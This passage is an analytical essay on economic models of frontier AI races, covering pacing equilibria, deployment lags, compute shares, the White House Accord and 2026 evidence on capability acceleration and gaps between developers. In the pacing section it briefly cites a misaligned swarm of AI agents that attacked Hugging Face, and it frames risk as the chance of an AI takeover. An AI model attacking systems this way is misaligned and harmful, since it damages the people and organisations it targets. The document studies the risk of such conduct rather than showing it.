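In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader who is on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead. The leader gets 0.345 by racing on, but only 0.340 if it paces until its rival catches up and both then race. If both firms would instead pace together once the rival catches up, the paper's formula gives the leader 0.370, so it slows down.

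Above the upper cutoff, the "only pacing" result rules out only the plan to race from every position, including when a firm is ahead and could make both firms safer by slowing down. Two level firms that both plan to race forever are still in a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard is, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down while its rival races on and sets the frontier.

The prisoner's dilemma that Axios described does not arise in this version of the model, because pacing is an equilibrium whenever two level firms on the threshold both prefer it. If executives mean it when they say they would slow down together, their companies are above the lower cutoff and may mainly need help with coordination.

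### More danger, more patience and faster safety

When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in the two conditions with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does. It is a weighted average of the hazards the firms would face during the race, with more weight on dates that contribute more to the value of racing.

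A higher hazard at any distance raises this average or leaves it unchanged, which favours pacing. Patience also favours pacing, because the worst hazards come late in a race and patient firms give them more weight. For example, suppose the hazard is 3 times the distance from the threshold and g is 0.9, so the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. When the discount rate r is 5, the effective hazard is 0.07 and racing is the only outcome. When r is 3, the effective hazard is 0.13 and either outcome is possible. When r is 2, it is 0.22 and pacing is the only outcome. Under a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

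Faster safety progress also favours pacing, but how strong this effect can get depends on the shape of the hazard. Under a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress always leaves pacing as the only outcome. This happens because the extra profit from racing almost disappears, while a firm that crosses the threshold still faces the full hazard.

Under a linear hazard, κ times the distance, a racing firm moves away from the threshold at speed 1 − g. When safety advances almost as fast as the firm, the firm gains little by racing but also meets little danger, and both shrink in proportion. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the cutoffs for κ therefore approach positive limits. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, their formulas give:

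| Safety speed, g | Pacing is possible if κ is at least | Racing is possible if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.02 | 4.08 |
| Limit as g approaches 1 | 2 | 4 |

If κ is 3, firms might race even if safety advanced at 99.9% of their top speed. If κ is below 2, they would not pace at any safety speed. Whether faster safety research can end a race depends on whether a small overshoot is already dangerous, which nobody has measured for AI.

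### Starting too far ahead of safety

The pacing equilibrium also depends on where the firms start. If two level firms are already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, and they will do so only if the wait is short enough. At a constant hazard of 0.3, the longest wait they accept is 0.04 units of time when g is 0.8 and 0.08 when g is 0.9. If the wait would be longer, they race forever and disaster is certain in the end, even at g = 0.9, which is in the "only pacing" region.

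A higher hazard makes firms willing to wait longer. At g = 0.9, raising the hazard from 0.3 to 3 lengthens the longest acceptable wait from 0.08 to 0.37. Patience matters here even though it does not affect the cutoffs under a constant hazard: halving r to 1.5 lengthens the wait to 0.26 with the hazard still at 0.3. (Fudenberg and Koh do not report these waits, which follow from their formulas.)

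This is a difficulty for a plan that slows development but rules out a pause. If capabilities are already ahead of safety, developing at speed g keeps the gap and the danger constant. To remove the danger, developers would have to go slower than g for a time. Amodei argues that a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. On that view, capabilities may not be far past the threshold, so a moderate slowdown might still be enough.

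A firm that is ahead of its rival has a further reason not to pace. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, so a leader that slows down gives up its lead. With g at 0.8 and a hazard of 0.3, a leader at the threshold paces only if it is less than about 0.06 units ahead. At g = 0.9, it paces no matter how far ahead it is. When the hazard grows with distance, a leader may also race past the threshold and wait for its rival later.

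Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He therefore has a different arrangement in mind, in which followers slow down too. InfoCom reported that he also wants tighter export controls on China, arguing that a larger American lead would give companies more room to be careful. In the model, if g is 0.8, a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 can pace for 0.5 units of time before a racing rival catches up. But it would give up its lead this way only if the hazard were above the upper cutoff, or if it expected the rival to start pacing once the two were level.

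### When the best models stay hidden

In the version described so far, each firm always sees what its rival can do. But AI companies often use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A new model becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only L units of time after a firm develops it.

A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can now race for a time L before its rival finds out. By then, it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms race from that point on. Pacing is an equilibrium only if this is worth no more than pacing. With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a constant hazard λ, the two are equal when

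(1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ) = 0.4, where x = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

The first term is the value of racing while the rival still paces, and the second is the value of racing after it has found out. At λ = 0.8, x is 0.448 and L is 0.35. At other hazards, the longest lag that sustains pacing is:

| Hazard | Longest lag | Lead when the rival finds out | Cheating firm's profit relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
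| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 3.7 times |

Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below 0.5. It holds at any lag when the hazard is 1 or higher, because racing ahead is too dangerous even against a rival that never reacts. Both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every hazard, as in the version without a lag.

The lag creates something like a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.6 and a lag of 0.2, the outcome is worth 0.40 to each firm if both pace and 0.38 if both race, but neither can trust the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress before release, for instance to evaluators who work inside the company.

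That is close to Amodei's plan, but he wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. To shorten the lag in the model, they would also have to tell the company's rivals about its internal capabilities, or at least warn them when it speeds up. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

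The lag matters so much partly because hidden models in this version are harmless until release. If they were dangerous from the moment a firm built them, and pacing kept these internal models on the threshold, a cheating firm would face the danger at once but still wait for the extra profit. In the example with a hazard of 0.6, secretly racing ahead would then not benefit the firm at any lag. This variation is not in the paper. The legislation that Amodei proposes would require companies to assess the risks of internal training and use, so he does not treat unreleased models as harmless.

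### Two kinds of safety progress

Because the threshold rises by itself, the firms never have to choose between safety research and speed, unlike firms in models where labs pay for safety knowledge. Real companies can affect the speed of safety work. For example, InfoCom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to move more than 100 others. If a firm could raise g at its own expense, its rival would benefit too, so each might leave the work to the other.

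Safety progress may also depend on capabilities. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If so, g is low when models are weak and rises as they improve, and a long pause could slow safety research.

Safety work that reduces the danger above the threshold, instead of moving the threshold, can backfire in the model. Suppose g is 0.5 and better emergency measures lower the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4. Two firms that could have paced without any risk now both prefer to race, with a 33% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. Their racing adds more risk than the emergency measures remove, as sometimes happens with states in Stafford and colleagues' model. Moving the threshold faster never affects the equilibrium conditions in this way.

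### Faster AI and speed limits

If developers' top speed is m instead of 1, the cutoffs become (m − g)(α − β) and (m − g)α. (This follows from measuring time in different units, and the two results below are not in the paper.)

AI that speeds up AI research would raise the top speed, m. With g at 0.9 and a hazard of 0.3, doubling m raises the cutoffs from 0.1 and 0.2 to 1.1 and 2.2, so the only possible outcome changes from pacing to racing. If safety research also became twice as fast, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4. Racing would still be possible, because profits would grow twice as fast while the hazard per unit of time stayed the same.

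A legal speed limit lowers m and can help even if it is well above the speed of safety progress. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.3, firms only race. A limit of 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, so pacing becomes possible. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model may help to build its successors. This would work as a speed limit, although nobody knows how much it would slow development. InfoCom reported that Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

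### More firms, other profits and unknown danger

A third developer that always races can undo the pacing of the other two. Once it passes them, its models determine the level of danger, and holding back only reduces the other two developers' profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not study companies and countries together.

Under the exponential profit formula, each unit of capability raises profit by the same percentage. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can also work with other profit functions, which may differ between the firms. If the hazard is low enough for racing to be a credible threat, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm values it at least as much as racing, now and at every capability it will later reach. If α and β were both going to double one day, two firms with g at 0.8 and a hazard of 0.3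 would prefer to race from then on, so they could not agree today to pace forever.

This result covers fewer cases than it seems to. It requires the hazard to be at most 1 − g times the smallest percentage gain that a firm can get from its own progress. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, that gain falls towards 0.3 as a firm takes over the market. When two firms are level, their profits also grow by 0.3 per unit of capability, so under a constant hazard they prefer pacing only if the hazard is at least 0.3(1 − g). The proof therefore applies only when the hazard is exactly 0.3(1 − g).

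Both firms also know where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it is. If they disagreed, the more optimistic firm would decide the outcome. With g at 0.8, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.1 would race whatever its rival believed. Pacing would be just as hard to sustain if the firms agreed about the hazard but disagreed about whether they had reached the threshold.

### If firms can respond to the whole history

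Fudenberg and Koh also study all subgame-perfect equilibria, including those in which a firm rewards or punishes its rival's past behaviour. They prove that two level firms on the threshold always race when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

With α = 2 and β = 1, the right side is 5. In the example with g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.3, the left side is only 3.3, so the proof does not cover it. Permanent pacing is still impossible in that example, but the firms might find some other form of cooperation.

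More cooperation isn't always safer. When firms are patient enough (r + λ < α) and a constant hazard is between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. Both expect more profit than they would from pacing, but they have to leave the threshold to get it. The first turn lasts at least one unit of time, so at a hazard of 0.3 that turn alone carries at least a 26% risk of disaster.

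At high risk, they prove a limit on how dangerous any subgame-perfect equilibrium can be if r is above α and g is above one half. A firm can pause and rely on its rival, now alone in front, to slow down for fear of disaster. If pausing guarantees the firm a higher payoff than racing together would, the two cannot race forever. But the guarantee is weak. With g at 0.9, α at 2, β at 1 and r at 3, it exceeds the value of racing only when a constant hazard is above about 14, which is 70 times the upper cutoff of 0.2. For hazards between 0.2 and 14, the proofs do not settle whether two level firms might still race until disaster strikes.

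## A race fitted to an 18-month takeoff

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, safety improves by itself, whereas in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies have to give up computing power for safety research. In Gan's model, a shared rule on capability research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6% but lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69. The figures under the rule depend mostly on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time.

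### From compute to capability and danger

At full speed, a company puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. The speed of progress rises with the square root of research compute. With the same compute, AI at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as AI at the start.

A company therefore has to cut research sharply to slow down much. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period by only four months, because a slower company has more compute when it reaches each later stage. Under the common rule, companies put 0.06% of their compute into research. But after 69 months their compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is over 40% of what a racing company uses for research at the end of its 18 months. The result assumes that companies keep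 doubling their compute for nearly six years while using hardly any of it to improve their models.

The model includes both state risk, which builds up for every month that a system is in use, and step risk, which depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast. They contribute equally at full speed. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S).

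With a 5% safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard of every later system by 64%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and a company that quadruples its safety share learns only 1.5 times as fast. Growth in total compute and improvements in AI speed up capability research but not safety research. This assumption makes early delay look more useful than it would be if weak models can teach researchers little about the dangers of later ones, as Amodei argues.

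Delay reduces the danger only if companies learn enough in the meantime. If every company halves its research share, the risk falls from 75% to 66%. If safety knowledge did not grow, and the risk at full speed were still 75%, the same slowdown would raise it to about 77%. (The last figure follows from Gan's formulas.)

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard summed over the whole takeoff. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. At a research share of 50%, a month of extra learning removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard and a month of extra exposure adds 2.6, so the value of a month is about 8.3%. A one-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

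A company accepts another month of delay only if its value exceeds a hurdle. Suppose each of three level companies has a stake of 1, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize of 3. Each then expects 2 if all goes well. By finishing a month earlier, a company gains in two ways:

- It gets its money sooner, which is worth 0.25%.
- Its chance of the prize rises from 33.3% to 35%, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it expects.

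The total gain is 2.75%. The company's haste also adds to the shared hazard, but Gan assumes that each company causes only a third of that hazard. A company that speeds up by a month on its own therefore loses only a third of the value of a month. It keeps speeding up until that loss equals 2.75%, which happens when a month is worth 8.25%.

With N companies, a monthly discount rate of r, decisiveness of κ per month and a prize that makes up a share π of everything the companies stand to earn, the hurdle is

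Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the main case, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. If all the companies move together, none can gain on the others and they bear the whole hazard between them, so the hurdle is r. If they act separately but a lottery awards the prize, the hurdle is Nr. The table also includes a case in which companies still compete for the prize but each counts all the danger its own research adds.

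| | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate companies, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Competition for the prize, own danger counted in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

How much of the risk is due to the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. The common rule lowers the risk by 69 points, and ending the contest alone would lower it by 63. If companies were first made to count all of the danger they create, the risk would fall by 42 points, and ending the contest would then remove only the other 27. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders,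 the contest accounts for 65% of the 69 points.

### What the fit can and cannot show

Gan took the main inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. The example supposes three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, numbers offered "for the sake of example". It also supposes that the risk would be around 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead treats 40% as the risk after a one-year pause at the start, and calculates from this how productive safety research must be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, notes that nobody has measured this productivity.

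Gan fitted decisiveness to a research share of one half, so the race's 18-month length is an assumption. The contest accounts for 94% of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle, but that figure also comes largely from the fit, which attributes whatever discounting and shared danger cannot explain to the contest. A small prize that depends heavily on speed would also fit as well as a large prize that depends on it less.

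The fitted decisiveness is sensitive to what companies believe about the risk. If the risk at full speed is 75% and they know it, a one-year lead has to multiply a company's odds of winning the prize by 2.5 to explain why they race so fast. If they think the risk is 25%, a factor of about 1.1 is enough (a figure that follows from Gan's results). Someone who sees companies racing therefore cannot tell whether the market strongly rewards speed or the companies are optimistic about the danger.

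Fear of catastrophe is also the only thing that restrains research in the model, because a company's payoff excludes customers' payments during the takeoff period. A real company may hold back research compute because it needs the revenue. If so, the fit wrongly attributes that restraint to caution and understates the strength of the contest, which has to outweigh the lost revenue as well as the danger. The 50% share is uncertain too. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan reports that, according to one company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers, compared with 55% in the model.

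Fitting the race to a different research share changes its risk moderately, to 66% for a share of 25% and 79% for a share of 75%. Changing decisiveness has a larger effect. With half the fitted value, companies put 8% into research, take 29 months and face a risk of 49%. With twice the fitted value, they put 95% into research, take less than 15 months and face a risk of 81%. That is the highest research share the model allows, and it means they serve no customers. None of these changes affects the common rule, because companies that all move at the same speed cannot gain on each other, however decisive a lead is.

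### Shorter takeoffs and smaller dangers

The table keeps decisiveness at its fitted value and varies the length of the takeoff at the usual 50% research share. Gan adjusts the other inputs so that the risk at that share is still 75%.

| Takeoff at 50% research | Share chosen when racing | Racing takeoff | Racing risk | Common-rule takeoff | Common-rule risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 10% |
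| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 65 months | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 5% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 4% |

Companies race harder when the technology advances faster. The same danger is packed into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more hazard and delay achieves less. With a 9-month takeoff, an extra month of exposure adds 6.4 percentage points of hazard instead of 2.6, while the benefit of learning hardly changes.

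This is also why Gan cannot fit the model to takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. With a 9-month takeoff, the value of a month is highest at a research share of 16% and falls beyond it. If Gan chose decisiveness so that the hurdle matched the value of a month at a 50% share, a company at that share could do better by either racing to the limit or slowing almost to a stop. The fit also fails if a year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49%, or if state risk makes up more than about 79% of the danger. In each case, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the extra exposure.

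Lowering the risk at full speed to 25%, and refitting decisiveness, changes which cause of the race matters more:

| Risk at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Hurdle for a racing company | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if companies count all their own danger | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Contest's part of the difference in risk, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

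If the risk is 25%, most of the problem, on average, comes from companies ignoring the danger they cause each other. A regulator who thought the risk was 75% might focus on weakening the contest, for example by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model. One who thought it was 25% would have more reason to make companies liable for the harm they cause.

If decisiveness kept its old value instead, companies facing the lower danger would race at the 95% limit and the risk would be about 30%. Below a risk of about 12%, Gan cannot fit the model at all, because discounting and shared danger alone would already push companies past a research share of 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. Below about 4%, companies acting together would choose to go at least as fast as in the 18-month race.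 (The figures of 30% and 4% follow from Gan's formulas.)

### Better safety research and more of it

The next table varies how productive safety research is, with decisiveness at its fitted value.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if the research share stays at 50% | Share companies choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the main case | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Main case | 75% | 50% | 75% |
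| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research improves, companies go faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, a smaller loss than in some of the budget models. If research is very productive, little danger is left for an extra month to remove. Companies also go faster when research gets worse, because if it is unproductive they learn too little in an extra month to make the wait worthwhile. At half the main-case productivity, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three companies behave alike.

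Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every company must put 25% of its compute into safety, they all put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. According to Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept capability research at 50%. If the companies also follow a common rule on capability research, the risk is 4%.

However, one country may be unable to follow a rule that takes 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best constant research share is 7.7%, and the risk is still 47%.

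Most of that remaining risk comes from keeping the safety share at 5%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a single company that puts all its compute into safety research for the first year and then repeats the full-speed path. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth for capability research and can keep the rest on safety research. The risk is 8% after the same 30 months, even with less productive safety research than in the main case. But customers get no service during those 30 months, and a regulator would have to impose the plan because the model gives competing companies no reason to follow it.

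### How many companies

With two companies, the research share falls to 11%, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, companies race at the 95% limit and the risk is 81%. Each additional company reduces the others' share of the danger and gives each of them one more rival to win the prize from.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more companies make a race more dangerous, but their companies share a fixed pool of resources. Gan gives each new company its own full supply of compute, but reduces the danger from each so that total danger at a given research share stays the same. This assumption is convenient but not realistic. If each company caused the same danger however many there were, the hurdle would be 7.5% with two companies, 8.3% with three and 7.5% with five, so adding companies beyond the third would make each one slightly more careful. Total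 risk would still rise with every company up to five, the most that Gan tried, because each brings its own danger.

### One company slows down

If one company alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of this reduction comes from the careful company's own systems, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

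The careful company would have only about a 1% chance of the prize, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. Each rival's payoff would more than double, because it would face less danger and one fewer serious competitor. Under a rule that bound all three, every company would expect more than three times as much as in the race. (These payoffs, and the 61%, follow from Gan's formulas.)

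The rivals' reaction also depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than three times each company's stake, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times the stake, so rivals don't react to a slight slowdown.

A voluntary promise to keep to the common rule would not hold in this model. If two companies kept it and the third went back to a research share of 50%, the third would raise its expected payoff by about 40%, and the risk would rise from 6% to about 40%. The promise fails partly because the companies in Gan's model choose a research share only once, so they cannot respond to a cheat by racing too. The threat of that response sustains pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

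They might still come too late, because compute that companies accumulate during a slowdown would let a cheater advance quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which this leaves so little time to respond that a pause between two countries can last at most 18.9 months.

### Publishing every finding

In the model, if each company published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the common rule's pace without any limit on research. Publication would prevent any company from getting ahead and change how each one weighs the danger. One company's research would bring the arrival date forward for all three by a third as much as if they had all sped up, and would add a third as much danger. Each company would therefore weigh the whole danger against the benefit of an earlier date, as the companies would if they decided together. If they stopped competing for the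 prize but kept separate frontiers, their research share would be 0.33% instead of 0.06%.

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, openness can make a race more dangerous, because it brings teams closer together and a team can still win by being slightly less careful. In Gan's model, extra research gives a company no advantage, because its rivals receive the results immediately. Partial openness could therefore be dangerous, because companies would be close together but could still gain from what they keep private. Gan points out that even a delay before publication would restore some of the competition.

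The model leaves out that foreign rivals would also read whatever the companies published. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, so it considers publishing all research less attractive if the United States does it alone than as part of an international deal. For domestic regulation, it proposes publishing only safety research, partly to help with enforcement. Auditors may be unable to tell safety work from capability work, but a company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors will get the results.

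### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies need not publish the audit results.

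In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model, in which speed depends on the research share, because the accord leaves each company free to choose its own share. If the audits led every company to raise its safety share to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also put more into capability research.

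Audits could still affect speed in ways that Gan does not consider. An auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to delay a model. Audits could also change what companies believe about the danger. In the race model, with decisiveness at its fitted value, companies that put the risk at 25% choose the maximum research share of 95%, while companies that put it at 75% choose 50%. Audit findings that raised their estimates would therefore slow them down, and reassuring findings could speed them up.

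The accord's signatories acknowledge that its steps might later become law, but a law requiring the same audits would still let each company choose its own speed. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would limit speed directly by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. By calculation from the formulas in Gan's model, these minimums would lengthen the takeoff period to about 33 months and cut the risk to about 12%. The delay would probably be shorter, because the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute devoted to capability research would. With 10% of compute in effect going to capability research, the takeoff period would last about 28 months.

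## What is known about the real values of the inputs

The numbers in race models are mostly illustrative, but evidence from 2026 gives some idea of how fast capability is growing and how far apart developers are. How much a developer gives up by taking safety precautions is much more uncertain.

### Whether capability growth is accelerating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long human experts take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after 2023. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each unit of capability raises profit by a fixed percentage, so a constant doubling time would count as steady growth in capability if profits rose in proportion to the horizon.

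The time horizon is a poor measure of the newest models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Because the range is so wide, the newsletter Understanding AI cautions that the apparent acceleration may be noise. Other measures show acceleration more clearly. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of it on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

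The most detailed evidence comes from eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The speed-up is 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4.

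METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI may be improving more slowly on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of the real research tasks the company's AI could complete grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. This is consistent with METR's finding, which concerns another company and tasks with clear success criteria. But profits and danger may depend more on AI's performance on messy work than on its benchmark scores.

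Growth looks faster than it was in 2024, at least at Anthropic, but it is less clear whether it will keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on compute for training and experiments. As the easy ideas run out, the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and Cotra estimates that it would need to be perhaps tenfold today. Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model report a speed-up of about twelvefold, although people judge their own productivity imperfectly.

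The AI Futures Project took METR's report as a reason to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | AI replaces the best human researchers |
|---|---|
| Full model, fitted to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
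| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on software research per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. The group has also changed its forecasts before, which is another sign of uncertainty. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, the group's most bullish member gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

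All of them now expect that to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If AI had not yet fully automated coding in early December 2026, surpassing those experts before 2028 would mean a takeoff period of less than 13 months. At about that length, the companies in Gan's model race at the highest speed it allows.

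In the earlier pacing example with a hazard of 0.3 and safety advancing at 90% of the firms' top speed, doubling that top speed left racing as the only outcome. If safety research has not sped up too, any speed-up above 1.2 times has the same effect. At 1.1 times, the lowest figure in METR's analyses, pacing is still possible.

### The gap between developers

Most published estimates compare the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the gap by finding how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score on a fixed index. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

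Other measures give longer gaps. The software nonprofit Mozilla calculated a gap from METR's time horizons, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some private. Epoch AI has published an average gap for its general index and, in October 2026, a gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

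| Measure | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, earlier average | 3 months |
| Raschka's fixed index, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Time horizon, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is widest on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on, so the shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. Hardware limits also widen the gap. The best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on the index Mozilla uses, a larger gap than the four-month figure suggests.

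It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that open models' time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Raschka's figures show no such trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

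These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, and they don't measure the gap between the leading American companies. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A gap could also close suddenly. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

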